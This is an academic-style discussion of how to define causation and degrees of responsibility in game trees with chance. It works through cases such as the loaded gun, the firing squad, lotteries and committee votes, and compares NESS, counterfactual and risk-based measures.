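The partial-plan reading goes wrong in the painter's case because the instruction "kill the victim if the wall is red" does not specify what the shooter does if the wall is white. The shooter might not fire in that case, so the instruction guarantees the death only when combined with the decision to paint the wall. The action-type reading avoids this problem because "kill the victim" guarantees the death whatever the colour. But under this reading, the second throw is also sufficient to break the window, so it counts as a cause even though the window was already broken.

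Under the partial-plan reading, in games with perfect information and no chance, a decision is a cause exactly when a different action at the same node would have left some way to avoid the event. This is because removing one decision from the full set on the path adds only the outcomes that follow the other actions at that node to those already possible. If any of these added outcomes lies outside the event, the decision was necessary. If they all lie inside it, removing the decision can never make a sufficient set insufficient.

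This rule never counts a decision made after the event has become certain, so it excludes the second thrower and the member who votes against U too late. When all three members vote for U in the roll-call, it counts members 1 and 2 but not member 3. However, it sets a very weak condition for earlier decisions. The shooter might have spared the victim if the wall had stayed white, but he might also have spared him in front of a red wall.

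Whether the painter should count as a cause depends on why the shooter fired. If red paint was the agreed signal to kill, the painter contributed to the death. Baier and colleagues' test of causal responsibility captures this difference because it takes the shooter's whole strategy into account. The painter is causally responsible if the shooter would have held fire had the wall been white, but not if he would have killed anyway.

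They discuss a similar case with three guards. Guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 does not fire it, and guard 3, who has seen everything, kills the prisoner with another gun that was already loaded. If guard 3 would have fired anyway, he alone is causally responsible. If he fired only to impress the others by finishing a job they had begun, guard 1 is causally responsible too. On the partial-plan reading, guard 1 is a cause whatever guard 3's motive, even though nobody fired the gun that guard 1 loaded.

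Counting a decision as a cause only if it passes the test under both the partial-plan and the action-type reading gives the expected verdict in all three cases, but this rule fails if the second thrower throws with his eyes shut. His two nodes then form one information set, so all three readings give the same verdict, that his throw is a cause of the broken window. It makes little sense for his throw to be a cause only if he does not look, since the window is already broken either way.

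This failure is partly due to the game tree, which represents a hidden earlier move the same way as a simultaneous one. As a result, the tree does not show that the window was already broken.

### When two actions are the same act

The action-type reading also needs information that the game tree alone lacks. Suppose a technician connects a trapdoor to one of two buttons, left or right. An operator who can see the connection then presses one of the buttons. The technician connects the left button, the operator presses it, and the victim falls.

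Apart from the names of the actions, this tree is identical to the painter's. In both, each of the first player's two actions leads to a node where the second player can either kill the victim or not. But connecting the trapdoor to the left button seems more like loading a gun than painting a wall. A rule that uses only the shape of the tree and its information sets must give the technician and the painter the same verdict.

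The action-type reading can separate them, but only if the actions are named the right way. If we call the operator's act "press left", it does not guarantee the death, because the technician might have connected the other button. The technician is then a cause. If we call the same act "press the live button", it guarantees the death by itself, and the technician is no longer a cause. The game tree does not determine which actions at different nodes count as the same act, so someone has to decide.

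A causal model does settle it, because each act is a value of a variable, and that value means the same thing whatever values the other variables take. In the painter's case, the equation is *D* = *S*, where *S* is the shooting and *D* is the death, as before. The wall does not appear in it. For the trapdoor, let *T* be the button that the technician connects and *P* the one that the operator presses. The victim dies exactly when *T* = *P*, so this equation includes both people's acts and differs from the painter's, even though the two bare trees are the same.

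Game theorists have combined the two kinds of model. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines a causal game as a network of variables, each representing chance, an agent's decision or what an agent wants. According to the paper, causal games have advantages over game trees in explainability and complexity.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) shows how to translate causal games into game trees and back. Each variable in the causal game corresponds to a group of nodes in the tree, called an intervention set. These sets provide the grouping that the action-type reading requires.

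An ordinary game tree can already link actions at different nodes by putting the nodes in the same information set. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes information sets as restricting how a game can unfold under causal constraints. But the link depends on whether the player can tell the nodes apart, not on whether she would be doing the same thing at each. If a shooter checks whether the gun is loaded, her actions are no longer linked, even though she pulls the trigger in the same way as before.

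### Action types in stit logic

The same difficulty arises in stit logic, the logic of "seeing to it that". Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, points out that standard stit models represent an action as a particular event at one time and place, so they cannot group several events together as, say, shootings. *Causal Agency and Responsibility* (2021), by Baltag, Canavotto and Smets, adds action types to the models and then defines both the but-for test and the NESS test.

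Canavotto's first example also shows why guaranteeing an outcome is too strict a test of causing it. Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, stands still with fear. Any jury would say that Alice killed Dan, but in standard stit logic she does not see to it that he dies, because Beth could have prevented his death.

To correct this, Baltag, Canavotto and Smets add an "opposing" relation, which holds when one action interferes with another. They ask what an action would lead to if nobody interfered with it. Alice's shot would lead to Dan's death, so it is a potential cause, but Beth's standing still is not. They then apply the but-for or NESS test to the potential causes to find the actual ones.

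The 2021 account provides the action types missing from a bare tree, but it covers only simultaneous actions completed in one step. It therefore does not deal with a loader followed by a shooter, or with a late thrower.

In *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, Streit finds counterexamples to each stit definition of responsibility he considers, and argues that such counterexamples cannot show which definition is preferable. The same doubt applies to a table of three cases. It can show that each reading is sometimes wrong, but a different choice of cases might make another reading look best.

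### Keeping track of the state of the world

The case of the late thrower requires a record of what is already true when someone acts, in addition to action types. Action languages, which computer scientists use for planning, provide this record by describing the world as a series of states, each a list of facts, and events by the facts they change. Sarmiento and colleagues put the NESS test into such a language as part of a program meant to check automated agents' actions against moral rules.

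In their system, an event directly causes a fact if the fact was false before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true until the time in question. If an outcome depends on several facts, the test identifies the events that made each of them true. Some events, such as a gun firing, happen automatically once certain facts hold, and the test also traces the causes of those facts.

In the main example, two factories are upstream of a village. A speaker factory discharges enough waste to make the water untreatable. A few hours later, a medicine factory discharges the same amount because its treatment plant is out of order. Only the speaker factory is a cause of the village's loss of water, because the pollution was already over the limit before the second discharge. If both factories discharge at the same time, both are causes.

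The same rule excludes the second thrower, even if his eyes are shut, because his stone cannot break a window that is already broken. It can also give the expected verdicts in the other two cases. If the gun fires automatically once it is loaded and someone has pulled the trigger, the loader and the shooter both cause the death. The painter does not cause it, because the colour of the wall is not one of the facts that make the gun fire.

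These verdicts depend on how the modeller describes the actions. If "shoot the loaded gun" is instead a single action that kills the victim directly, the loader again doesn't count as a cause, because tracing the causes back stops at the shooter's voluntary action. Sarmiento and colleagues, whose system has this stopping rule, recommend the more detailed description for a separate reason. In the runaway trolley case, they argue, pulling the lever should change the trolley's course and not directly kill the person on the other track, because otherwise the model makes pulling a lever look like shooting someone.

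Karimian and colleagues also combine named moves with a record of facts. In their version of the Suzy and Billy story, Suzy needs two throws to break the bottle with her small stones, while Billy needs only one with his large stone. If Suzy's second stone breaks the bottle and Billy throws afterwards, his throw belongs to no chain of causes. If he throws at the same moment as her second throw, there are two separate chains, one of Suzy's moves and one of Billy's. Everyone in these games can see all the past moves, so this approach counts Suzy's first throw as a cause without hiding anything from Billy.

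Someone who acts later can still be a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues describe an electric circuit, inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which closing any one of several switches will electrocute a person once the power is on. Someone closes one switch early. Later, someone closes a second switch just as someone else turns on the power. Closing either switch is a cause, because the victim had not yet received a shock when the second one closed. Sarmiento and colleagues considered counting only the earlier switch, but decided this would confuse causation with responsibility.

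Who counts as a cause in the committee also depends on when the votes take effect. If U passes as soon as it has two votes, members 1 and 2 cause it to pass in the unanimous roll-call, and member 3's vote comes too late. If the chair counts the votes only after everyone has voted, all three members are causes, because every pair of votes is sufficient when the chair counts them. What the members have heard makes no difference in either case. The game tree is the same for both procedures, so the modeller has to add the committee's rule about when a proposal passes.

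## Why chance can leave no sufficient set of decisions

Under Heitzig and Hiller's NESS definition, an avoidable event always has a cause when only the players move and no play passes through the same information set twice. When nature also moves, the event may have no cause because, as Heitzig and Hiller note, even the set of all the decisions that led to the outcome may not be sufficient for it. Their rule against responsibility voids applies only to trees without chance or ambiguity nodes, so the definition does not break it.

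The set *D*(*v*) contains only the players' decisions on the way to the actual outcome *v*. Two outcomes can share every decision and differ only in how chance turned out. If one of them lies outside the event, the full set is not sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient either, because removing decisions can only add compatible outcomes. An avoidable event therefore has a NESS-cause exactly when every outcome that contains all the actual decisions lies in the event.

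Halpern's election, which bad weather would have cancelled, has no cause for the same reason.

### A lottery, a gun and a firing squad

Suppose a player can choose a safe option or a lottery with a 99% chance of harm. He chooses the lottery, and harm follows. His decision could also have led to no harm, so it is not sufficient for the harm. Under the sufficiency test, he is therefore not a cause of the harm, and nobody else could be.

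If the lottery were certain to cause harm, his decision would be sufficient and he would be a cause. At any lower probability he is not a cause, whether the chance of harm is one in a million or 99%. Heitzig and Hiller list it as a desirable property that slight changes in probability should not cause large changes in responsibility, but here responsibility jumps from none to full when the probability rises from just below 100% to 100%. If the modeller keeps the harmless branch in the tree with probability zero, the definition still treats it as a compatible outcome, so the decision is not sufficient even at 100%.

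In a variant of the gun case, nature rather than a person determines whether the gun is loaded, through an ambiguity node at the root. The shooter does not know whether the gun is loaded, pulls the trigger and kills the victim. "Shoot" is the only decision on this play, and it is not sufficient for the death, because the victim would have lived if the gun had been empty. The shooter is therefore not a cause of the death. The result would be the same with a chance node. But if a person had loaded the gun, "load" and "shoot" would together have been sufficient, and the shooter would have been a cause.

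It is hard to accept that someone can shoot a person dead without causing the death. Even by the benchmark of strict causation, the shooter is a cause here, because his shot made the death certain. In trees without nature, the decision that made the event certain is always a NESS-cause, but in this tree it is not. The NESS result also depends on what the shooter knows. If he could see that the gun was loaded, his decision would be "shoot the loaded gun", which guarantees the death, so he would be a NESS-cause.

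The result also conflicts with Heitzig and Hiller's principle of independence of others' agency. Under this principle, replacing one player's decision node with an ambiguity node that has the same branches should not change anyone else's responsibility. They suspect that the NESS definition violates the principle when the replaced node shared its information set with other nodes. But replacing the loader's node still clears the shooter of responsibility, even though that node is the root of the tree and alone in its information set, so the definition violates the principle in more cases than they identify.

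In the 2020 paper's version of the case, no player loads the gun. In Hiller and Heitzig (2021), *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, one person loads it and passes it to another. Under the NESS definition, the shooter counts as a cause only in the second version.

The third case comes from Baier and colleagues. Ten marksmen form a firing squad. Exactly one of their rifles, chosen by chance, holds a live bullet. The marksmen know this, but they don't know which rifle it is. Each can fire or refuse, and we can assume that none sees what the others do.

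| Who fires | Outcomes compatible with all ten decisions | Those in which the prisoner lives | NESS-causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten men | 10 | 0 | All ten men |
| Everyone except one man with a blank | 10 | 1 | Nobody |

If all ten men fire, the prisoner dies whichever man has the bullet, so the ten decisions are sufficient. Any nine of them are not sufficient, because the remaining man could have the bullet and refuse to fire, and the prisoner would then survive. Each decision is therefore necessary for the set to be sufficient, and the nine men who fired blanks are causes along with the man who fired the bullet.

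Now suppose one of the men with a blank refuses to fire. The prisoner still dies, but the ten actual decisions are also compatible with the refuser having had the live bullet, in which case the prisoner would have lived. The full set of decisions is therefore no longer sufficient for the death, so under this test nobody is a cause, not even the man whose bullet killed the prisoner.

The committee would face the same problem if it drew one of its three ballots at random and followed that vote. All three members are causes of U passing if they all vote for it, but if one votes against and U still passes, nobody is a cause. Heitzig and Hiller examine this method, known as "random dictator", under strict causation and find that a group is responsible only if it includes every voter and all of them voted for U. They conclude that assessments based on deterministic causation differentiate too little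 to be useful where chance plays a large part.

### Adding nature's moves to the set

Wright's version of the NESS test avoids this problem with the gun because his sets can contain any kind of condition. "The gun was loaded" can belong to a set whoever or whatever loaded it. One way to repair the definition for game trees is therefore to include nature's moves in the sets, each as a pair of a node and the branch nature took there.

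This makes the shooter a cause again, because "nature loaded the gun" and "the shooter shot" are jointly sufficient and neither is sufficient alone, so both are causes. It also narrows the conflict with the principle of independence of others' agency. If a player's node was alone in its information set, replacing it with a move by nature does not change which sets are sufficient, so nobody else's status changes. The principle can then fail only for nodes that shared an information set, which is the exception Heitzig and Hiller state.

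Even if it makes no sense to hold nature responsible, a move by nature can help to complete a sufficient set, just as the presence of oxygen can help to explain a fire. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) considers treating the environment's choices as causes, but raises the question of whether it is reasonable to blame nature and focuses on causes that involve agents.

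For the firing squad, the repair works only in part. If one man with a blank refuses, the position of the bullet and the shot from the rifle that held it are jointly sufficient, and the man who fired that rifle is the only player who is a cause. If all ten fire, however, the nine men with blanks are still causes, because all ten shots form a sufficient set without the position of the bullet, and each shot is necessary in that set. The test allows this set even when we know where the bullet was and therefore know that nine of the shots had no effect.

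The repair fails in the lottery under the original reading of a sufficient set, where an outcome is compatible with the set only if its path contains every element of the set. Nature's move "the lottery ends in harm" can occur only after the player has chosen the lottery. That move is therefore sufficient by itself for the harm, so the player's choice is never necessary and nature is the only cause.

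This verdict also depends on how the modeller draws the tree. Suppose nature moves first and hides the result from the player. Nature's move is now "the lottery would end in harm", and no harm follows if the player chooses the safe option, so his choice is necessary and he is a cause. Heitzig and Hiller's condition of independence of ambiguity timing is meant to rule out such differences. It requires the verdict to stay the same when the modeller moves an ambiguity node ahead of a player's decision, provided that the player still cannot see the result. They expect their NESS definition to satisfy this condition, but the version with nature's moves added does not.

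The partial-plan reading, which treats each element as an instruction for what happens if play reaches a given point, gives a better result here. The instruction "If he plays the lottery, it ends in harm" still allows him to choose the safe option, so his choice is necessary and he is a cause.

But suppose both options are lotteries, one with a 1% chance of harm and the other with a 99% chance. The player chooses the 1% lottery, and harm occurs. "If he plays the 1% lottery, it ends in harm" does not by itself guarantee harm, because he might have played the other lottery and avoided harm. His choice completes the sufficient set, so he is a cause of the harm even though he took the safer option.

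This verdict is defensible if it is only about causation. Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, lists causes that lower the probability of their effects as one of two kinds of counterexample to the view that causes raise probabilities. A careful surgeon's operation can kill a patient who would probably have died without it. The verdict is less appealing when we compare players, since someone who had chosen the 99% lottery would have been a cause in the same way. And if the other lottery had been certain to cause harm, the player who chose the 1% lottery would no longer be a cause, because, given nature's move, harm would have followed whichever lottery he chose. So the difference between 99% and 100% matters again, this time for the lottery he rejected.

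### Requiring less than a guarantee

Another possible fix is to leave nature out of the sets and call a set sufficient if it makes the event probable enough. With a threshold of 95%, choosing the lottery with a 99% chance of harm over the safe option would be a cause of the harm.

To apply a threshold, we need the probability of the event when some players' decisions are left open. Heitzig and Hiller decline to assign probabilities to players' moves, and the firing squad shows how doing so can go wrong. Suppose we give each man whose decision is open an even chance of firing. If nine men fire and the tenth man's decision is open, the probability of death is 9/10 + 1/10 × 1/2, or 95%. Adding the tenth man's refusal lowers it to 90%. With a threshold of 92%, the nine shots are therefore sufficient on their own but not together with the refusal.

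That cannot happen under the original definition, because adding decisions to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Eight shots give a probability of only 90%, so each shot in the set of nine is necessary. All nine men are therefore causes, but only because that set omits the refusal. Halpern's strong sufficiency is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

A threshold on the probability that a set of decisions guarantees avoids the problem. Let *g*(*D*) be the lowest probability of the event across all combinations of strategies that follow the decisions in *D* and all ways the ambiguity nodes could turn out. The set *D* is sufficient if *g*(*D*) is at least the threshold *t*. Adding a decision to *D* can only rule out combinations, so it can't lower *g*(*D*), and any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. Heitzig and Hiller use a similar "guaranteed likelihood" in one of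 their measures of responsibility.

For the firing squad, *g* is one tenth for each man who fires, since any man whose decision is open might refuse. This gives the following results:

| Threshold | All ten men fire | One man with a blank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | All ten are causes | Nobody is a cause |
| 90% | All ten are causes | The nine who fired are causes |
| 10% | All ten are causes | The nine who fired are causes |

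The test uses only the probabilities before the draw, so no threshold lets it distinguish the man who had the bullet from the men who had blanks. It also does not count the shooter with the chance-loaded gun as responsible unless the gun was very likely to be loaded. If the probability was one half, his shot guarantees only a 50% chance of death. If an ambiguity node decided whether the gun was loaded, his shot guarantees no positive probability of death.

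The threshold also creates sharp boundaries. With a threshold of 95%, someone who chooses a lottery with a 99% risk of harm over one with a 94% risk is a cause of the harm. If the alternative carried a 96% risk instead, he would not be a cause, because the risk would be at least 96% whatever he chose, and the empty set of decisions would already be sufficient.

### Keeping the actual draw

Baier and colleagues' notion of causal responsibility, which is not a sufficiency test, holds nature's actual moves fixed and handles the gun and the firing squad well. The shooter could have prevented the death by not firing. In the firing squad, the man with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility, whatever the other nine do. Strategic responsibility gives each man a tenth, including anyone who refuses, because only all ten together could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival in advance.

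Causal responsibility also gives the expected result for the player who chooses a 99% lottery over a safe option, because the safe option would certainly have prevented the harm.

Under this definition, it is possible that no one is causally responsible when both options carry some risk. Suppose the player chooses the 99% lottery over the 1% lottery and harm follows. The definition holds nature's moves fixed only at the information sets that the actual play visited. The play never reached the 1% lottery, so either result is still possible there. The player would be responsible only if he had an alternative that avoids harm in every remaining case. He has none, so neither he nor anyone else is causally responsible.

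A player who raises the probability of harm by 98 percentage points is therefore assigned no responsibility, because the alternative also carried some risk. Baier and colleagues regard such responsibility voids as intended. That is reasonable when nobody could affect the harm, but not when the player could have made it very unlikely.

### What might have happened

One could instead require only that the alternative *might* have avoided the harm. Beckers takes this approach in recent work on causal models. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) drops the usual assumption that the values of the causes fix a unique value for the effect, so an equation may give several possible values, with no probabilities attached. A companion paper, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025), defines causation for these models.

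The definition starts from how chance actually turned out. In an imagined alternative, an equation keeps its actual result unless one of its inputs changes, in which case every result the equation allows is possible again. An outcome depends on an act if it might have been different had the person acted differently.

Beckers illustrates this with two treatments, each of which sometimes works. A patient receives the usual treatment and does not recover. The patient might have recovered with the other treatment, so the failure to recover depends on the choice of treatment. Likewise, whichever of the two lotteries the player chose, the other might have turned out well, so his choice is a cause of the harm. This result agrees with the partial-plan reading and, like that reading, does not distinguish the cautious player from the reckless one. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version for future work.

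The shooter whose gun was loaded by chance is a cause too. His decision does not affect whether the gun is loaded, so when we imagine him not firing, the gun stays loaded and the victim lives.

To handle preemption, the full definition also allows the dependence to appear in a simplified version of the model. We simplify a model by removing an arrow between two variables and letting the effect take any value that the missing input could have given it. In the firing squad, we can remove the arrow from the bullet's position to the prisoner's death. If all ten men fire, the prisoner is still certain to die. If any one of them holds fire, the prisoner might live, since that man might have had the bullet. Each man's shot, even a blank, is therefore a cause.

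If one man with a blank refuses, the definition does not permit this simplification, because the death would no longer follow from what the men actually did. Only the man with the live bullet is then a cause. The NESS test gives the same verdicts once its sets include nature's moves.

Other definitions of "what might have happened" are possible. Barbero (2023), in a later revision of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, suggests that Beckers's counterfactuals stay closer to the actual world, but argues that only his own version preserves the predictive power of causal statements.

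### Replaying the game with the same luck

A third approach is to fix how random steps would have turned out on the paths not taken. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) takes this approach for a standard model in which several agents act step by step in a random, partly hidden environment. It rewrites each random step as a fixed function of what came before and a separate noise variable. Because all the randomness is in the noise variables, their values and the players' strategies together determine the whole play.

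Changing an agent's action, keeping the noise the same and running the game again shows what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. If the change affects what a later agent sees, the later agent responds as its strategy prescribes.

Holding the noise fixed also repairs the NESS test, although the paper does not use this method for that purpose. One first draws all of nature's moves, including those that would have mattered only on other paths, then removes every branch that conflicts with the draw and applies Heitzig and Hiller's definition to the remaining tree.

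- *The gun:* the gun is loaded in every remaining outcome, so "shoot" is sufficient and the shooter is a cause.
- *The firing squad:* the live bullet is in one man's rifle in every remaining outcome. His shot is sufficient alone, and he is the only cause, whether or not anyone refuses.
- *The lottery against a safe option:* the lottery ends in harm in every remaining outcome in which the player chooses it, so he is a cause.

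The remaining tree has no chance or ambiguity nodes, so the earlier proof that somebody is a cause applies to any event that was avoidable given the actual luck, provided the same condition on information sets holds. Adding decisions to a sufficient set still leaves it sufficient, because the definition has not changed.

An ordinary game tree does not show what nature would have done on other paths. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that different choices of functions and noise can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect claims about causes.

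The two lotteries show how large the difference can be. Suppose the 99% lottery is a wheel with 100 equally likely numbers that ends in harm on numbers 1 to 99. The 1% lottery could end in harm on number 1 of the same wheel, on number 100 of the same wheel, or on one number of a separate 100-number wheel. All three versions give each lottery its stated probability of harm. For each version, the table gives the probability that the other lottery would have been safe, given that harm followed from the one chosen.

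| Where the 1% lottery ends in harm | The player chose the 99% lottery | The player chose the 1% lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Number 1 of the same wheel | 98/99 | 0 |
| One number of a separate wheel | 99/100 | 1/100 |
| Number 100 of the same wheel | 1 | 1 |

If the player chose the 99% lottery, he is very likely to be a cause in all three versions. If he chose the 1% lottery, he could be anything from certainly not a cause to certainly a cause, depending on the version. As long as nobody can play both lotteries at once, past results cannot show which version is right.

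In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues use Gumbel-Max noise models, which satisfy a condition called counterfactual stability. Roughly, a different action should not change the result to one that the action has made relatively less likely. In the lottery, this condition selects the first row of the table. A player who was unlucky in the 1% lottery would also have been unlucky in the 99% lottery, so the cautious player is not a cause. This conclusion is sensible here, but the condition is an assumption, and if the two lotteries use separate wheels, the second row is correct.

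Even after fixing the noise, we still have to choose a test of causation. Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the but-for test and adapt it to games in which people respond to one another. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it already contains poison. He poisons it the first time and leaves it alone the second. To save the victim, we would have to stop him both times, since otherwise he would use his second chance. Under the ordinary but-for test, his *not* poisoning the water the second time is therefore part of the cause of death.

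They avoid this by dividing the changed actions into two groups. An action belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it in the replay. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. The assassin would have found clean water at his second chance, so only the first poisoning is a cause. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for this fault and a related one changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated those degrees.

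### When nobody knows how chance turned out

All methods that use the actual draw assume that an investigator can find out what it was. After an execution, someone may be able to examine the rifles, but in other cases the evidence shows only what the agents did and that harm followed.

Khan and colleagues deal with this by considering every run that fits the agents' actions and ends in the observed effect. An action *certainly* causes the effect if it is a cause in all of these runs, and *possibly* causes it if it is a cause in at least one. In their example, a robot moves to two risky locations in turn, either of which may make it vulnerable, and it ends up vulnerable. The first move is certainly a cause, because it either made the robot vulnerable or put it where it could reach the second location. The second move is only possibly a cause, since the robot may already have been vulnerable.

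If nobody learns which rifle held the bullet, each marksman who fired is possibly a cause of the prisoner's death, and certainly a cause only if nobody else fired. This describes what an investigator knows more accurately than the verdict that all ten are causes or that nobody is. But simply restricting the NESS test to runs in which the harm occurred would fail, because every set of decisions, including the empty one, would then be sufficient, and nothing would be a cause.

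Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use probabilities instead. They estimate which noise values could have produced the observed play, sample from them, and average each agent's degree of responsibility over the sample. If both lotteries use the same wheel, as in the first row of the table, a player who suffered harm in the 99% lottery would have an average responsibility of 98/99, and one who suffered it in the 1% lottery would have 0.

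They tested their method on three card games, comparing its results with the responsibility they would have assigned if they had known the noise and had unlimited computing power. When the observed play gave too little information about the noise, the approximation could be poor even with unlimited computation.

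## Measuring responsibility by added risk

When chance affects the outcome, it can be hard to establish whether a choice caused the harm, but it is often easier to establish how much the choice raised the probability of harm. For the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, writing in 2008, the causal link needed for responsibility is that "the choice increases the objective chance that the outcome will occur". Heitzig and Hiller build their measures on this account and express degrees of responsibility as probabilities.

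Unlike degrees of responsibility based on the Shapley value, Heitzig and Hiller's are not shares of a fixed total. They want to allow for the view that if two people shoot a third at the same moment, each is more than half responsible.

### Four ways to measure the increase

In Heitzig and Hiller's model, the probability of the event depends on the strategy σ of the group being assessed and on a scenario ζ. A scenario fixes the other players' moves, the results of ambiguity nodes and, where the group cannot tell which node of an information set it is at, the actual node. Together, σ and ζ leave only chance nodes unresolved. Let ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ) be the resulting probability of the event from node *v*, and let *v*ₐ be the node that action *a* leads to.

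- **The guarantee measure** uses γ(*v*) = min over σ and ζ of ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ), the probability that remains even if everyone does their best to prevent the event. An action scores γ(*v*ₐ) − γ(*v*). In plain words, the group is responsible for making some amount of risk unavoidable.
- **The worst-case measure** uses μ(*v*) = min over σ of max over ζ of ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ), the lowest probability that the group can be sure of not exceeding. An action scores the highest μ(*v*ₐ) across the information set, minus μ(*v*). The group is responsible for giving up protection that it could have secured.
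- **The risk measure** uses ω(*v*, ζ) = min over σ of ℓ(*v*, σ, ζ), the best that the group could do if scenario ζ were true. An action scores ϱ(*v*, *a*) = max over ζ of [ω(*v*ₐ, ζ) − ω(*v*, ζ)]. The group is responsible for the most damage its action might have done in any scenario.
- **The negligence measure** subtracts the smallest risk available, so an action scores ϱ(*v*, *a*) − min over *b* of ϱ(*v*, *b*). The group is responsible only for risk that it could have avoided taking.

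Under each measure, the group's responsibility for an outcome is the sum of its scores for the decisions that led there.

| Choice | Guarantee | Worst-case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60% chance of harm instead of 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firing a gun that may be loaded, and is | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing a gun that may be loaded, but isn't | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One vote for U in a secret majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
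| *u* of *N* votes for U under random dictator | *u*/*N* | *u*/*N* | *u*/*N* | *u*/*N* |

In the first case there is only one scenario, because there is no other player or ambiguity node. The lowest achievable probability of harm is 10% before the choice and 60% after choosing the riskier option, so every measure gives that choice a score of 0.5. Choosing the 10% option scores 0. Choosing a 99% lottery over a 1% lottery scores 0.98, and the opposite choice scores 0. These scores are the same whether or not harm follows, because luck after the last decision doesn't affect them.

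In the gun case, only the guarantee measure depends on whether the gun is loaded. If it is loaded, firing raises the guaranteed probability of death from 0 to 1. If it is empty, the guaranteed probability stays at 0. The other three measures use the scenario in which the gun is loaded, because the shooter could not tell whether it was, and so give a score of 1 in either case.

A single voter in a secret majority vote cannot make U certain to pass, so the guarantee measure gives 0. She cannot protect against U either, because the others may pass it without her, so the worst-case measure also gives 0. But her vote decides the result in the scenario where the other votes are evenly split, so the risk measure gives 1. Voting against U carries no risk, so the negligence measure also gives 1.

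A voter's score does not depend on how the others actually vote. Each of the three committee members scores 1 if all vote for U, and a member who casts the only vote for U also scores 1, even though U fails. An opinion poll predicting a landslide for U does not excuse a voter either, because guesses about other people's votes do not count.

Under the random dictator rule, a group that casts *u* votes for U raises the probability of U by *u*/*N* in every scenario. In the committee, each member who votes for U scores 1/3. The graded measures are a clear improvement here, because under the NESS test nothing counted as a cause when one member voted against U and U still passed.

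### Conditions that separate the measures

Heitzig and Hiller compare the measures using eleven conditions, which they call axioms. Seven of them concern responsibility for what has already happened:

| Condition | Guarantee | Worst-case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps: without chance or ambiguity, some group is responsible for every avoidable harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Every group has a way to stay blameless | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
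| Firing a gun that turns out to be empty brings full responsibility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Throwing a stone at a window that would have broken anyway brings full responsibility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The timing of ambiguity makes no difference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merging one player's successive decisions makes no difference | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A larger group is never less responsible than a smaller one within it | Yes | No | No | No |

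The other four conditions concern forward-looking responsibility. The worst-case measure meets five of the eleven conditions, and each of the other measures meets seven. Each condition is met by at least one measure, but Heitzig and Hiller conclude that they have not found a best measure.

The condition on harmless gambles reflects a view about moral luck, the problem of judging people for things outside their control. Two people who each fire a gun that may be loaded make the same choice, and Heitzig and Hiller do not want the one with the empty gun to escape responsibility by luck. But this condition conflicts with the one on group size. If member 1 casts the only vote for U, she scores 1 on the risk measure, while the committee as a whole scores 0 because its other two votes made U certain to fail.

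The guarantee measure fails the condition on timing. Suppose nature determines whether the gun is loaded, and the victim dies. If nature's node comes before the decision to shoot, the shooter's score is 1. If it comes after, the score is 0, because the gun might still be empty and so the shot does not guarantee death. Hiller and Heitzig (2021) adopt a repair suggested in the appendix to the 2020 paper, which lets the best case range over the whole information set. The repair does not help in this example, because the shot still makes death certain in the first tree but not in the second.

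None of the conditions covers the timing of chance events, which causes a problem for all four measures. Suppose the committee uses the random dictator rule but draws the number of the deciding ballot before the vote and seals it in an envelope. Nothing important has changed, yet each member now has an information set with three nodes, one for each ballot. Scenarios include these nodes as possibilities but not their probabilities. In one scenario a member's own ballot decides the outcome, so her risk and negligence measures for a vote for U rise from 1/3 to 1. Her worst-case measure is 0, and her guarantee measure is 1 or 0 depending on whose number is in the envelope.

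Three of the four measures can count a branch with zero probability if the agent cannot distinguish it from other branches. For example, if the tree contains a "loaded" branch with probability zero, and the shooter cannot distinguish it from the "empty" branch, these measures still assign him full responsibility for pulling the trigger. This contradicts Heitzig and Hiller's statement that all four measures ignore zero-probability branches. A modeller who wants scores to reflect known probabilities has to place chance nodes after the decisions they affect.

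### When nobody can know which choice is right

Heitzig and Hiller's hardest case is a simplified picture of climate science around 1970. Humanity must decide whether to heat the Earth without knowing whether an ice age is approaching. Heating prevents a disaster if one is approaching and causes a disaster otherwise.

Each option would be wrong in some scenario, so the risk measure gives humanity a score of 1 whatever it does. This makes responsibility unavoidable, even if humanity happens to choose correctly. The negligence measure subtracts the smallest available risk, which is also 1, so humanity always scores 0, which leaves a responsibility gap if disaster follows.

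An election with three options can have the same structure. Suppose nine people choose between an unacceptable option, U, and two acceptable ones, A and B, and the option with the most votes wins. Three voters form a bloc. If they all vote for A, they may split the opposition to U, since B might have won with their support. The same problem arises with A if they vote for B. Every way of voting therefore has a risk of 1, so the negligence measure gives the bloc a score of 0 even if all three vote for U. This is hard to defend, because voting for U can never help to defeat it. Under approval voting, where people may support several options, the bloc can support both A and B at no risk. Voting only for U then has a negligence score of 1.

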